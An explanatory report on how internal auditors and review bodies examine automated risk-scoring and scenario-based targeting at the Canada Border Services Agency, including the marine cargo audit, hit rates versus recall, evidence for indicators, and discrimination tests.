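# Internal audit of automated risk-scoring systems whose flags are reviewed by human officers

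## What happens between an automated flag and an officer's decision, and what is there to audit?

Border, tax, benefit and police agencies receive far more cases than their staff can examine, and many use software to choose among them. The software checks each traveller, shipment, tax return or claim against written rules, or scores how likely it is to involve a violation, and flags some cases for attention. An officer then reviews the flag and decides whether the case goes further. Internal auditors, who work inside the agency but outside the programme that runs the software, check whether this process works as it should. They have to examine the software and the human judgement together, because a mistake that starts in one can show up in the other or go unnoticed in both.

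The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) is a good first example because its own auditors and several outside bodies have published on how it selects air passengers and sea cargo.

### From data to result

The process starts with data from outside the agency. Airlines must send CBSA the identity and travel document details of every passenger bound for Canada, along with whatever their reservation systems hold on itinerary, baggage, seat and payment. Shipping carriers and freight forwarders send similar notices about cargo. CBSA's internal *Audit of the targeting process in the marine mode* found that the cargo data were at times inaccurate or incomplete. Officers would then ask the carrier for more information, and if the problem remained when the ship docked, they might refer the container for examination only because they could not determine its risk. To check this step, an auditor needs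 the original message, the time it arrived and any request for more information.

Next, the system selects cases to flag, which it can do in two ways. One is to use a scenario, a written set of conditions that flags every case matching all of them. Suppose a customs agency writes a scenario with three conditions: the container comes from port P, it holds ceramic tiles, and the importer registered less than six months ago. A container of tiles from port P whose importer registered eight months ago meets only two of the conditions, so the scenario does not flag it.

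A risk score adds up points for the features of a case. Suppose the same agency gives 40 points for port P, 25 for tiles and 30 for an importer less than six months old, and flags everything that scores above a threshold of 60. The container that the scenario missed now scores 65, for port P and tiles, so the system flags it. Staff may set these weights by hand, or a classifier, a model that learns from past cases, may calculate them. Either way, the agency can flag more or fewer cases by changing the threshold, whereas widening a scenario requires rewriting a condition.

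Scenarios go wrong when their conditions are out of date or were never backed by much evidence. CBSA's auditors found that nobody had updated the risk rules in the main marine system for ten years. Scores can go wrong because of the weights, the threshold, or both. To check a scenario, the auditor needs its dated text and a log of the cases it matched. Checking a score requires the inputs, the model version, the resulting score and the threshold in force that day.

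CBSA has used both designs. It once gave air travellers individual risk scores, then replaced them with scenarios to match the American method, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canada Border Services Agency* (2017). It has since moved back towards predictive tools. CP24's *Border agency expands use of tool to identify ‘higher-risk travellers’* (2025) describes an indicator that draws on several databases in real time. CBSA had piloted it at six land crossings since 2023 and planned to have it at all land crossings by late 2027.

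When a scenario flags an air passenger, an officer at the Canada Border Services Agency's (CBSA) National Targeting Centre searches government databases and open sources, including social media, and may ask other departments for information. For national security matters, the officer must also query the United States border agency. *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)*, by the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an outside body, describes the officer as trying to find out whether the initial concern can be "negated". If it cannot, the passenger goes forward. The officer therefore starts with a suspicion the system has already raised and looks for reasons to drop it.

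Two officers may judge the same file differently. CBSA's marine auditors found criteria for assessing a container but no formal definition of high, medium or low risk, which left each officer to decide what those levels meant. An officer may also make a sensible decision without recording the reasons. The possible records of this step are database query logs, the officer's notes and the written explanation that accompanies a referral.

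A referral is the officer's decision to send a case for examination. CBSA calls it a target, which is slightly misleading because it is only a notice to colleagues at the airport or port to take a closer look and does not mean that anyone has broken a rule. Officers also make some referrals for reasons other than risk. Marine targeting officers, for example, referred low- and medium-risk containers to meet the volumes CBSA had agreed with the operators of its examination facilities. Unless the record shows the reason for each referral, an auditor who treats them all as suspicions will misjudge both the risk-scoring rules and the officers.

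An examination can find nothing even when the referral was good. At an airport, a border officer questions the passenger and may search luggage or, with a manager's approval, a phone. At a port, staff scan or open the container. Officers or staff may miss what is there, or it may already be gone. The marine auditors pointed out that someone can tamper with a container before CBSA gets to it. The examination report should show when the search took place and how thorough it was.

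Last, somebody records a result, which takes some judgment. CBSA calls an examination "resultant" when it produces an enforcement action or useful intelligence. NSIRA noted that a resultant examination does not necessarily mean a confirmed violation, and that many scenarios led to results on a matter other than the one they were written for. Managers use these outcome codes to decide which scenarios to keep, and developers can use them to train a classifier, so a careless entry can affect which cases are flagged later.

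### Hit rate, recall and ground truth

Most published figures about such systems are hit rates, meaning the share of examined cases in which examiners found something. CBSA calls this the resultant rate. Recall is the share of all violations that the system, or the system and officer together, catch. Ground truth is whether a case really was a violation, which an agency learns only if someone examines the case properly.

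Suppose 10,000 containers arrive and 100 of them hold contraband. The system flags 500, including 60 of the 100. Officers review the 500 and refer 50 for examination. Of those 50, 25 hold contraband, and the examiners find all 25. The hit rate is 50 percent, which looks excellent. The system's recall is 60 percent, but the combined recall of the system and officers is 25 percent, because the officers cleared 35 flagged containers that held contraband. The agency has ground truth only for the 50 containers it examined, so it does not know about the 35 that its officers cleared or the 40 that its system never flagged.

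Hit rates can be very low in practice. CBSA aimed for 1.5 to 2.0 percent in marine cargo and achieved 0.9 percent in 2020–21 and 1.1 percent in 2021–22. The shortfall deserves an auditor's attention, but the figures alone don't show its cause. Stale rules, poor judgement by officers, referrals made to fill a quota, or smugglers reaching the container first would each produce it.

### How much of the choosing officers do

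According to the Privacy Commissioner's figures, CBSA had 188 national security scenarios in operation between 31 January 2016 and 31 January 2017. About 29 million people a year entered Canada by air. The scenarios matched about 60,000 of them, roughly 164 a day, and officers referred 552 for further examination.

The scenarios therefore matched about one traveller in 480, and officers then referred about one in 109 of those. Officers did everything between the match and the referral, and they cleared about 99 percent of the matched travellers. The proportion cleared was not this high throughout the air programme. NSIRA reported that in 2019–20, 15 percent of the passengers selected for a full risk assessment became targets. For national security, though, an audit of only the 188 scenarios would have missed most of what determined whether a matched traveller faced an examination.

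The same figures show how much a hit rate depends on where one starts counting. CBSA reported a 50.9 percent result rate for its national security referrals. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada considered this measure generous because it counted immigration problems, contraband and inconclusive interim results as successes. Even by CBSA's definition, about 280 of the 552 people referred produced a result, which is fewer than one in 200 of the 60,000 people the scenarios matched. The 50.9 percent rate reflects the combined work of the scenarios and the officers, so the scenarios alone should not be credited with it.

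CBSA told the Commissioner that it kept no active record of all the travellers who matched a scenario and whom officers then judged to be low risk. It did keep records of those it referred, so the Commissioner's staff drew their sample of 90 files from those 552. Short retention benefits people who have done nothing wrong, but it prevents an auditor from checking whether the more than 59,000 clearances were sound.

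### Internal audit and the other bodies that check

*Internal audit*, from the Office of the Comptroller General of Canada, describes the function as giving the head of a department assurance, meaning an opinion backed by evidence, about the design and operation of the department's governance, risk management and control. A control is any step meant to prevent or catch an error, such as a supervisor's second look at a new officer's referrals. Under the Government of Canada's 2020 policy, the chief audit executive reports directly to the deputy head, the official who runs the department, so the people who operate the targeting programme have no authority over its auditors.

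That independence is limited, because the auditors and the programme's managers ultimately answer to the same agency head. The auditors' opinion also covers only what they chose to examine. CBSA's marine auditors left the examination process and the detection equipment out of their scope, so they could report that the hit rate was below target but could not say how much of the shortfall was due to the examinations.

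Like internal auditors, programme evaluators work inside the department but outside the programme, and at CBSA the two functions share a directorate. The Government of Canada's *Policy on Results* defines evaluation as an assessment of "whether, why and how" a programme works, and evaluators use social science methods, including randomised trials. An internal auditor might ask whether CBSA has a working process for reviewing a scenario and follows it, while an evaluator would ask whether the scenario leads to more seizures than the agency would have made without it. In practice the two roles overlap, and an auditor who wants to judge whether a control is effective soon needs some of the evaluator's evidence.

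NSIRA is outside the agency. It may assess the agency against its standard criteria of legal compliance, reasonableness, necessity and efficacy, and against others it considers relevant. It can see classified files that journalists and academics cannot, but its recommendations are not binding. The Privacy Commissioner is also outside the agency but has a narrower focus, the handling of personal information.

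A national audit office works for the legislature. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Our vision* describes performance audits as assessing how well government organisations manage their activities and resources, not the merits of policy. The Auditor General could criticise CBSA for running its scenarios badly, but Parliament and the government decide whether Canada should screen passengers by scenario at all. The office does audit CBSA's systems. *Canada's new $800M customs tool is so glitchy* (Smith, 2026) reported the office's finding that staff were losing 92,000 hours a year to manual workarounds in the agency's duty-collection system.

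### Two views of the officer's review

Agencies and legislators generally regard the officer as a safeguard. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents that call for human oversight, including a Canadian requirement that a human make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. CBSA takes the same position on its machine-learning tool for exports in *Using automation to assess the risk of export shipments*, which has a section headed "Officers still make the decisions". This is reasonable, because a scenario works from a few data fields, while an officer can look at the whole file, notice an innocent explanation and let the person go. Officers who clear 99 matches in 100 are clearly not accepting the system's output automatically.

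An officer can correct a mistaken flag but not a missing one, because the system does not send the officer the cases it passes over. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) concludes from an experiment on routing outputs to reviewers that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, and not just on appointing competent ones, although the experiment did not test how well reviewers perform. CBSA's air programme partly makes up for missing flags, because its officers also pick some passengers by hand from flight lists.

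Green argues the opposite, that human review can conceal a system's faults. Part of the argument concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it: people act on wrong advice, and they overlook problems that the system failed to flag. Green also argues that once a policy names the officer as the decision-maker, the leaders who bought the system and set its rules can blame the officer when something goes wrong. This would be true even if officers were good at their task. Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and not the technology, though the department's leaders had chosen to use a tool the chief admitted was wrong about 96 percent of the time.

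There can also be cases where no one is blamed because no one is clearly responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out a condition called tracing, which is that one should be able to trace what a system did to a human who understood it and could influence it. When Aadhaar, India's national identity system, denied someone food at a ration shop, no identifiable person bore effective responsibility. Something similar could happen at a border, where an analyst writes the scenario and an officer refers the traveller, so each can reasonably say that the other made the decision that mattered.

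Green would keep human review but require agencies to produce evidence that it works before they rely on it. The Canadian figures cannot supply that evidence because they fit two explanations. Officers may have been correcting over-broad scenarios, as the design intends, or CBSA may have felt little pressure to narrow the scenarios because officers were there to clear the people wrongly matched. An auditor could begin to tell which by checking a sample of clearances and finding out whether anyone with the power to change a scenario ever learned how many of its matches officers had rejected.

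## How does an internal audit of such a system proceed?

Auditors plan an internal audit, gather evidence, report their findings and later check whether managers acted on them. CBSA has published enough about its marine targeting audit for readers to follow it through all four stages. The audit covered April 2020 to March 2022, according to CBC News' *Border officers relied on outdated intel to decide whether to search incoming* (2024). CBSA dated the report December 2022 but posted it online only around the start of May 2024, with some passages removed as sensitive.

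In 2021–22, CBSA processed 1.4 million commercial releases by sea and assessed 9,825 vessels. Officers at its National Targeting Centre had to assess all marine cargo and authorise its movement into the country.

### Deciding what to examine

The auditors started with a preliminary risk assessment, which listed five ways the programme could fail. The targeting method might be ineffective, go without regular review or make too little use of intelligence and regional knowledge. Barriers to choosing cargo by risk might go unnoticed or unresolved. Coordination between branches might be poor. The IT systems might not meet officers' needs. The reform projects then under way might finish late or achieve less than CBSA expected.

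CBSA's auditors drew their objective from this list. It was to assess whether the agency had "sufficient controls in support of effective risk-based targeting". This is narrower than assessing whether the targeting catches smugglers, because an agency can have every control an auditor would expect and still miss most of the contraband.

Besides examinations and detection equipment, the auditors excluded exports, a programme to modernise the ports, and CBSA's own projects to reform the targeting centre and finish its new cargo data system, eManifest. Because so much was changing, they wanted to concentrate on problems likely to last at least until the reforms were complete. This was sensible, since a detailed audit of something the agency is about to replace is of little use. But it meant that nobody examined the fifth risk, the risk that the reforms themselves would fail, even though they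 were CBSA's main response to several of the other four. The auditors did note that the replacement for the marine system was still many years away.

Last, they set three audit criteria, the standards against which they would compare what they found:

1. CBSA has a risk-based targeting method and updates it regularly.
2. The method makes use of intelligence and regional expertise.
3. The main programme areas coordinate well enough to identify and deal with barriers to risk-based targeting.

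The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, sets the standards for internal audits. Canadian federal departments must follow its framework except where it conflicts with government policy, as the Canada Border Services Agency's *Internal Audit Performance Results* explains. The marine auditors worked under the institute's older standards. The institute published its current *Global Internal Audit Standards* in January 2024, and they took effect in January 2025. Under these standards, auditors must plan by assessing the activity's risks, setting an objective and scope, and identifying criteria. They must then compare the facts with the criteria, look for the root cause of any gap and judge how much the gap matters. Afterwards they must confirm that managers carried out the agreed actions. Because the standards apply to audits of any activity, from payroll to ports,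 they do not include specific methods for testing a risk score or a scenario.

### Gathering the evidence

The auditors reviewed more than 250 documents and held more than 50 interviews with over 75 people. They analysed extracts of targeting data, observed operational meetings in the Atlantic, Pacific and Quebec regions, and visited the targeting centre and the container examination facility in Montreal. Their published list of methods does not include reperformance (independently recalculating the system's flags to see whether they matched) or reassessment of containers that officers had already cleared.

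Most of the problems the auditors found fell under the first criterion. The rules that nobody had updated for ten years were in TITAN, CBSA's main system for marine cargo, which was too old to change easily. TITAN also could not clear low-risk cargo automatically, so officers had to process every shipment by hand, which defeated much of the purpose of flagging. The enforcement manual dated from 2016 and referred to parts of the agency that no longer existed.

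Cargo targeting was more up to date than the ten-year figure suggests, because analysts had built a spreadsheet tool to work around TITAN. They updated it daily and could add new indicators quickly. In one project, they used travel history to identify suspicious containers, which officers then referred for examination.

Officers assessing cargo worked from criteria such as country of origin, type of goods and past enforcement against the shipper, but had no formal risk levels. The targeting centre made about 7,837 quality checks on cargo work in 2021–22. Reviewers looked at every referral by a new officer for six months and then at 20 percent, depending on the superintendent's feedback. Officers assessing vessels and crew had a matrix that defined high, medium and low risk, but their assessments had no quality review or performance targets.

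The lack of definitions also limited what the cargo checks could achieve. According to the logs, reviewers confirmed that officers had looked up the shipment in CBSA's systems and had chosen the correct type of examination. These are useful checks, but a large number of them can give too much assurance, because reviewers had no agreed standard for deciding whether an officer was right to call a container high risk.

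Importers paid for the referrals that officers made to fill agreed volumes, because outside operators run the examination facilities and charge importers fees that depend on how many containers CBSA selects. The auditors gave the high cost of examinations as another reason referrals did not always follow risk. If a facility can handle only a limited number of containers a day, a container sent to fill the agreed volume may displace one that officers had reason to suspect.

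During the audit period, officers assessed cargo twice, once before loading overseas and again before arrival. A 2019 legal opinion had concluded that CBSA had no legal power to stop a carrier from loading cargo abroad or to require foreign authorities to examine it. Officers nevertheless continued the first assessment until after the audit period, when CBSA dropped it because the data for the second were more accurate.

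The cargo hit rates were the only direct evidence of results. They were 0.9 percent and then 1.1 percent, against a target of 1.5 to 2.0 percent. The auditors accepted that some causes of the shortfall were outside the targeting centre's control and suggested that the agency consider other measures of success.

The programme did better on the second criterion. Officers received intelligence from the regions, headquarters and foreign partners, and had to complete a checklist to show that they had queried the relevant databases. They complained that too much of the intelligence came by email, that some was out of date when it reached them, and that the reports were long. A more serious complaint, for a system based on rules, was that they saw too little about broad trends that could suggest new risk indicators.

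On the third criterion, coordination, the auditors found that people across the agency knew about the problems and had discussed them in several committees, with little result. One committee's minutes recorded updates on marine targeting but no agreement on what to do next. The cargo targeting unit had drawn up its own plan to manage its workload, without enough involvement from other branches or a formal sponsor in senior management. The plan fell short of its aims, and CBSA put it on hold until the audit finished. Waiting for an audit before changing a process can be prudent, but it prolongs a known problem.

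### How an auditor builds a finding

Auditors usually build a finding from five parts so that a manager can see where each claim comes from and dispute it. The finding about outdated rules shows how the parts fit together.

| Part | What it covers | In the marine audit |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | What should be the case | CBSA has a risk-based targeting method and updates it regularly. |
| Condition | What the auditors found | Nobody had updated TITAN's rules for ten years, and CBSA had no set process for reviewing rules or measuring whether they worked. |
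| Cause | Why the gap exists | Staff created, changed and dropped rules as the need arose, and TITAN's old technology made changes difficult. |
| Effect | Why the gap matters | TITAN may flag cargo that no longer poses a risk, and CBSA may miss cargo that does. |
| Recommendation | What should change | CBSA should formalise how it identifies, assesses and updates risk indicators. |

The rules' age is a finding because the criterion required CBSA to check whether the rules were still good, and it had not. Without that criterion, their age would be only an observation, since a ten-year-old rule can still be a good one if smugglers have kept using the same route.

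The condition is the best-supported part of the finding, because auditors can establish from documents and system records when somebody last changed a rule. The recommendation addresses only one of the two causes. Managers might learn from a formal review that a TITAN rule was useless and still have a system that they could not easily change. Another recommendation in the report, on setting priorities for improvement, is more relevant to the technology but does not specifically include replacing TITAN.

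The effect is the weakest part. The auditors reasonably inferred that high-risk cargo "may not be identified", but they gave no example of a container that got through because a rule was old. They could have looked for evidence by checking whether TITAN had flagged each container in which examiners found contraband.

That test might have been difficult. The Canada Border Services Agency's *Evaluation of eManifest* (2024) found that the agency's systems could not connect the results of marine examinations to the referrals that led to them. Managers must therefore have calculated the hit rates of 0.9 and 1.1 percent some other way. The marine auditors reported both figures without explaining how managers had calculated them or whether anyone had checked them.

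### What the criteria left out

All three criteria concern how CBSA manages its targeting. The auditors did not themselves test whether the rules predict violations. If CBSA had reviewed every TITAN rule each January, reworded a few and recorded the date, it would have had a good case for passing the first criterion, even if the cargo the rules flagged was no more likely to contain contraband than cargo picked at random.

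Auditors have good reasons to rely on documents and interviews rather than test the rules themselves. Managers are responsible for showing that their rules work, and if they have never measured this, an auditor can report that failure without doing the measuring for them. Auditors who build their own test may also end up redesigning the programme, which would make it harder for them to audit it independently later. Such a review also costs much less than a study of predictive value, and the saving matters more when the system is due for replacement.

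Still, the auditors could have set a more demanding criterion without designing any rules themselves, by requiring CBSA to show that the cargo it targets produces violations more often than cargo it examines at random. The Canada Border Services Agency's *2026 to 2027 Departmental Plan* shows that between 0.14 and 0.22 percent of random commercial examinations produced a result in the three latest reported years. These figures cover other kinds of transport and later years, so they cannot be compared directly with the marine hit rates of about 1 percent. A like-for-like comparison for marine cargo would have revealed more about the targeting than the age of its rules did.

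The criteria also cover only missed violations, not the burden of examining people and goods without finding anything. At a hit rate of 1.1 percent, about 989 of every 1,000 examinations find nothing, and importers pay fees and face delays for those too. An auditor could reasonably have asked whether that burden was proportionate, or whether the rules had a sound legal and factual basis. NSIRA asked such questions about the air programme.

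### The recommendations and management's reply

The auditors made four recommendations. Apart from an item that CBSA removed from the published version, they asked the responsible vice-presidents to:

1. weigh the costs and benefits of referring containers because their data are incomplete, decide whether to continue, and deal with the practice of referring low- and medium-risk containers to fill volumes;
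2. formalise the process for identifying, assessing and updating risk indicators for cargo, vessels and crew;
3. refine the performance indicators for cargo and create some for vessels and crew;
4. identify priorities for marine targeting and draw up a strategy with clear timelines and regular monitoring.

Not every finding led to a recommendation. The auditors suggested a decision matrix for cargo, which would have given officers a common definition of each risk level, but only as a "management consideration", and the report contains no management response or action plan for it. They also made no specific recommendation about the absence of quality reviews for vessel assessments. Both gaps affect how officers use their judgement, and either would probably have been cheaper to fix than TITAN.

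Management agreed with everything, but its specific promises are more informative. It committed to a consistent process for keeping the risk indicators current and well documented, which is close to what the auditors wanted. On filling volumes, it promised to analyse the current referrals and "develop recommendations" that would serve both risk and volume requirements. The agency could keep that second promise and still send low-risk containers for examination.

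### What has happened since

Canadian departments publish how far managers have carried out their action plans, partly to show that audits lead to action, according to the Government of Canada's *Why publish key compliance attributes of internal audit?*. In an undated table from before the marine report went online, the Canada Border Services Agency reported that managers had carried out 25 percent of this audit's plan. Other audits in the table ranged from 0 to 75 percent. The agency gave no target for these figures and did not say which actions it had completed. Readers also can't tell from a single figure how quickly the work is progressing. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Internal audit key compliance attributes* describes the useful practice of keeping each audit in the department's table until managers have carried out the whole plan, and for at least six months afterward.

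Later documents suggest that progress on the technology has been slow. In July 2024 the Canada Border Services Agency's evaluators reported that officers were still using TITAN for marine cargo and that the agency had no timeline for completing its replacement. The agency's eManifest project, which ran from 2006–07 to 2018–19, was originally meant to support risk assessment for every kind of transport, but the agency put off the part that marine and air targeting officers needed. The evaluators did find a new team working on risk indicators, which is relevant to the second recommendation. Its 18 members came from six units and did the work on top of their regular jobs, without extra funding.

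CBSA also has a project to design and test a replacement for several of its old cargo risk systems, though the project description does not name TITAN. In one edition of its project list, the agency expected to finish by 31 March 2025 and had spent $5.2 million of a $25.8 million budget. A later edition, *Information Technology (IT) projects with a budget of more than $1 million*, gives an expected completion date of 31 March 2026 and spending of $7.2 million, about 28 percent of the budget.

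The published hit rates look better than the audit's figures, but they measure something different. The Canada Border Services Agency's *2024–25 Departmental Results Report* (2025) combines marine and air cargo and gives rates of 0.62 percent for 2022–23, 0.7 percent for 2023–24 and 1.3 percent for 2024–25, all above a target of at least 0.5 percent. The target in the marine audit was at least three times as high. In its plan for 2026–27, the agency introduced another indicator, which covers all commercial targets. It aims for at least 3 percent on this indicator but has no results yet. None of the plan's indicators for border management is specific to vessels or crew, although the agency may track some internally. Because the three measures cover different cargo, an outsider cannot tell whether marine targeting has improved since the audit.

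The marine auditors themselves noted that "risks have persisted" through earlier audits and evaluations, which they dated as far back as 2010. That date may be a slip, because the evaluation they list under 2010 examined the years 2014–15 to 2018–19. Either way, the risks are long-standing. PCB's *Audit Reveals CBSA Must Improve Marine Mode Commercial Program* (2019), a customs broker's summary of a 2018 audit, describes poor and inconsistent records of examination results, which made it hard to find new risk indicators or compare types of referral. That audit followed up one from 2012, which had also made recommendations about examination results. In 2024, the evaluators described a closely related problem with results that CBSA could not trace back to referrals.

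When the marine auditors wrote their report, recommendations from the 2018 audit were still outstanding. CBSA had reported that the recommendations from a 2015 audit of its national targeting and a 2016 evaluation of the targeting programme were closed. Managers close a recommendation by reporting that they have completed the actions they promised, but the risk may remain. For example, CBSA could close the recommendation on risk indicators by adopting a written review process while TITAN continued to run on its old rules.

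## How do auditors judge whether the targeting rules are justified?

To decide whether a rule should stay in use, an auditor has to examine the reasons for it. CBSA's marine auditors did not do this for individual rules. NSIRA did it for the scenarios that select air passengers, and the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national audit office, examined police profiles in its yearly audit of the justice ministry, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek* (2026).

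### What belongs in a scenario file

Each scenario should have a file that lets someone who did not write the scenario understand and challenge it. The gaps that the Canadian and Dutch reviewers found suggest seven items for the file. The table applies them to the invented scenario for ceramic tiles from port P.

| Item | Entry for the tile scenario | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Violation sought | Cocaine hidden in tile shipments | Could an examiner confirm it or rule it out? |
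| Legal basis | The smuggling offence and the power to use cargo data to look for it | Does the law allow this use of these data? |
| Evidence for each indicator | Separate evidence for the port, the tiles and the new importer | Does each document exist, and does it support that indicator? |
| Parameters | "Less than six months", counted from registration | Why six months and not three or 12? |
| Approval | Who approved the scenario, when and why | Was that person independent of the author? |
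| Expiry date | Twelve months after approval | Did the scenario stop then unless someone approved it again? |
| Review record | Matches, referrals, results and changes | Did anyone act on poor results? |

The file also needs every earlier version of the scenario. CBSA staff can create, change or delete an air passenger scenario in near real time, so an auditor without the old versions could easily compare last year's results with this year's conditions.

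### The violation and the law

CBSA's template covers the first two items. Staff must cite the legal provisions that a matching passenger may have broken and describe the scenario in general terms. NSIRA read the templates for the scenarios active on 26 May 2021 and compared them with the legal limits on passenger data.

The Customs Act lets CBSA use the data to enforce customs, immigration and other border laws, and every scenario met that condition. A separate set of regulations lets CBSA use reservation data only to find people who have or may have committed a terrorism offence or a serious transnational crime. A serious transnational crime must, among other things, carry a possible sentence of at least four years in prison. The regulations apply only to data that CBSA receives under immigration law, but the agency follows them throughout the air programme.

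In at least 28 scenarios, CBSA had not shown how the suspected violation met the four-year condition. It often cited a provision requiring foreign nationals to have the right documents, but the maximum penalty for breaking that provision is two years. In at least 20 scenarios, staff listed three or more serious grounds for refusing entry, such as threats to national security and organised crime, without explaining why each one applied.

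If a single scenario is supposed to catch terrorists, war criminals and gang members, every later test of it is weaker, because almost any serious result at the airport will count as a success and an auditor can't say what the indicators are meant to predict.

### Seven questions about the evidence

NSIRA then took a sample of 12 scenarios and examined both their supporting documents and their results. It put seven questions to the evidence:

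1. Is it objective and empirical?
2. Is the source credible and reliable?
3. Is it recent?
4. Does it connect the indicators to the violation in a meaningful way?
5. Do the indicators point to this violation in particular, or are they general?
6. Do they come from a large enough and representative sample?
7. Have they worked in the past?

Only one scenario passed. For the other 11, CBSA had not adequately justified the indicators.

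For nine of the scenarios, CBSA could not find at least one of the documents it had cited, and four scenarios relied on information more than five years old. The reviewers accepted that an agency may delete old material once it has something newer. But if it deletes the only evidence for a rule, it may no longer be able to show why the rule exists.

Most of the surviving documents came from sources that NSIRA considered objective, such as enforcement records and intelligence reports, but the exceptions included an opinion article full of speculation. A more common problem was a weak connection between the documents and the rule. In three scenarios, the reviewers could not see how the documents related to the suspected violation. In 11, the documents did not mention one or more of the indicators. Some of these indicators were closely related to characteristics that human rights law protects,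 such as national origin.

Eleven files also had too little information to judge the sample size, and 11 lacked information on the threat's likelihood and potential harm. Four contained nothing connecting the indicators to a confirmed violation. The file that passed used credible data, showed how common the problem was, linked the specific indicators to a large number of confirmed violations and explained the range chosen for each indicator. CBSA could evidently produce a good file, at least for a violation with many past cases.

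For the seventh question, NSIRA reviewed CBSA's results. In many scenarios, fewer than 5 percent of the passengers who matched had a "resultant" examination. Among passengers who were referred, the scenarios' hit rates ranged from 4.8 to 72.7 percent, presumably leaving out the three scenarios that produced no results in the two years examined. Results could also be good one year and much poorer the next. CBSA said that the pandemic had changed how people travelled and made it hard to know which indicators still applied. The agency kept no results from random examinations, so nobody could tell whether even the better scenarios outperformed random selection.

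The sample of 12 scenarios is small, and the published report does not give the total number. If the reviewers chose the 12 at random, 11 failures would still imply, with 95 percent confidence, that at least about two-thirds of all the scenarios would fail. But the test is mostly of a scenario's file, and a scenario with a poor file can still pick out the right passengers.

In the government responses that NSIRA published, CBSA agreed with all five recommendations. It said it was satisfied that justifications existed but accepted that it could document them better. The justifications may well exist, since CBSA staff have a large body of intelligence that they had not brought together in the files. But an outsider cannot tell whether an undocumented justification ever existed, and under human rights law the agency must show the justification.

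CBSA promised to add the evidence for each indicator to its governance framework for scenarios, which would meet the reviewers' main complaint. Its plan to continue annual reviews of scenarios is less reassuring, because any reviews already taking place had left in use scenarios that relied on information more than five years old. CBSA says it set up the framework, with two committees and a documented review process, after an earlier recommendation from the Privacy Commissioner, so an auditor who checked only that the framework existed would have passed it.

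### Why a few past cases mislead

Sample size matters because indicators drawn from a handful of seizures may describe the people officers happened to catch and reveal little about the violation. Suppose an analyst compares three drug couriers on ten yes-or-no details, such as whether they were men, travelled alone or paid in cash. If each detail is true of half of all passengers, and the details are unrelated to each other and to drugs, there is still a 94 percent chance that all three couriers will be alike on at least one detail by coincidence. With 30 couriers, this would almost never happen.

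A larger number of seizures does not help if officers were already searching some people more than others. Suppose groups A and B each send 1,000 passengers a year through an airport, and ten in each group carry drugs. Officers search 300 people from group A and 30 from group B. On average, they will catch three couriers a year from group A and about one every three years from group B. An analyst who looks only at the seizures will conclude that belonging to group A is a risk indicator, although the two groups smuggle at the same rate. A scenario with that indicator will send officers to search more people from group A, and the extra seizures will seem to confirm the indicator.

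To guard against this, the file has to include the searches that found nothing. In the example, officers found drugs in 1 percent of their searches of group A and probably found none in their 30 searches of group B. That is little evidence that group B is safer. Even if almost 10 percent of group B carried drugs, 30 random searches would find none about one time in 20, so the agency does not know whether the groups differ.

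NSIRA warned that indicators based on too small a sample may simply describe people who have been the subject of past enforcement, and that a few isolated cases can reinforce a stereotype. The reviewers therefore wanted to know how many passengers each indicator was based on, but 11 of the 12 files did not show this.

### The discrimination test

Canadian law allows CBSA to use nationality, age or sex in a scenario only if the agency can justify doing so. NSIRA applied two broadly similar tests, one under the Canadian Human Rights Act and the other under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution. In both, the reviewer asks whether the rule draws a distinction on a protected ground, whether the distinction adversely affects people, and whether the agency can justify it.

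Some targeting rules openly rely on personal characteristics. Global News' *Airline passenger vetting in Canada could amount to racial profiling* includes an example from Daniel Therrien, then Canada's Privacy Commissioner, in which an operator could search for all Egyptian men aged 18 to 20 who had visited both Paris and New York. This search selects people by sex, age and nationality, and uses travel history only to narrow the group.

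Other distinctions are harder to see. NSIRA found that CBSA's steps to prevent protected grounds from dominating its scenarios did not always work. Some indicators that were supposed to describe behaviour were closely tied to national origin. Others, such as travelling on a passport, were so broad that they excluded hardly anyone.

An auditor can test how much each condition narrows a scenario by running the scenario on old passenger lists and removing one condition at a time. Suppose a scenario for men of nationality N who travel on a passport matches 400 people. Without the passport condition it matches 404, and without the nationality condition it matches 90,000. The passport condition makes the scenario look more specific than it is, since it excludes only 4 people, while much of the narrowing comes from nationality.

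The effects begin with the officer's searches, before the passenger reaches the airport, and continue with any examination there. The reviewers considered these effects on time, privacy and equal treatment adverse, and thought they could worsen an existing disadvantage, particularly for people who go through the process repeatedly.

The agency then has to justify the distinction. The Human Rights Act requires a bona fide justification, which NSIRA took to mean recent, reliable and documented evidence that the indicators predict the harm reasonably well. Under the Charter, the government must show that the limit on equality has a basis in law, is rationally connected to a pressing objective, restricts the right as little as possible, and has benefits in proportion to its harms. An indicator with no evidence fails early because the agency cannot show the rational connection, and even a well-supported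 indicator could fail if a less intrusive method would give the same security.

NSIRA found a risk of prima facie discrimination, meaning that there were distinctions and adverse effects that would amount to discrimination unless CBSA could justify them. It did not conclude that CBSA had discriminated. To go further, the reviewers would have needed facts that CBSA did not collect, including the demographic make-up of the passengers affected at each stage.

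### Testing all the scenarios together

A set of scenarios can burden one group heavily even if each scenario selects few people. Suppose an agency has ten scenarios, each for a different travel pattern but all limited to men of nationality N. Each matches 50 of the 10,000 such men who arrive in a year, or 0.5 percent. If the scenarios match different people, together they select 500, or one in 20. If one in 500 of all other travellers is selected, these men are 25 times as likely to come under scrutiny. Someone who reviewed the scenarios individually would see ten small, specific rules and miss this difference.

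NSIRA found that the national security scenarios, taken together, focused disproportionately on one type of passenger, even though each had its own mix of indicators that seemed specific to a particular threat. The published report leaves out which type. CBSA reviewed its scenarios individually, and it was unclear whether anyone regularly assessed their combined effect.

An auditor could run all the active scenarios against one past passenger list, count each person once and compare the share selected in each group. The auditor could then count how many people matched on several trips. This would also show how much each scenario contributes. If nearly everyone flagged by one scenario also matches another, the agency would lose little by dropping the first.

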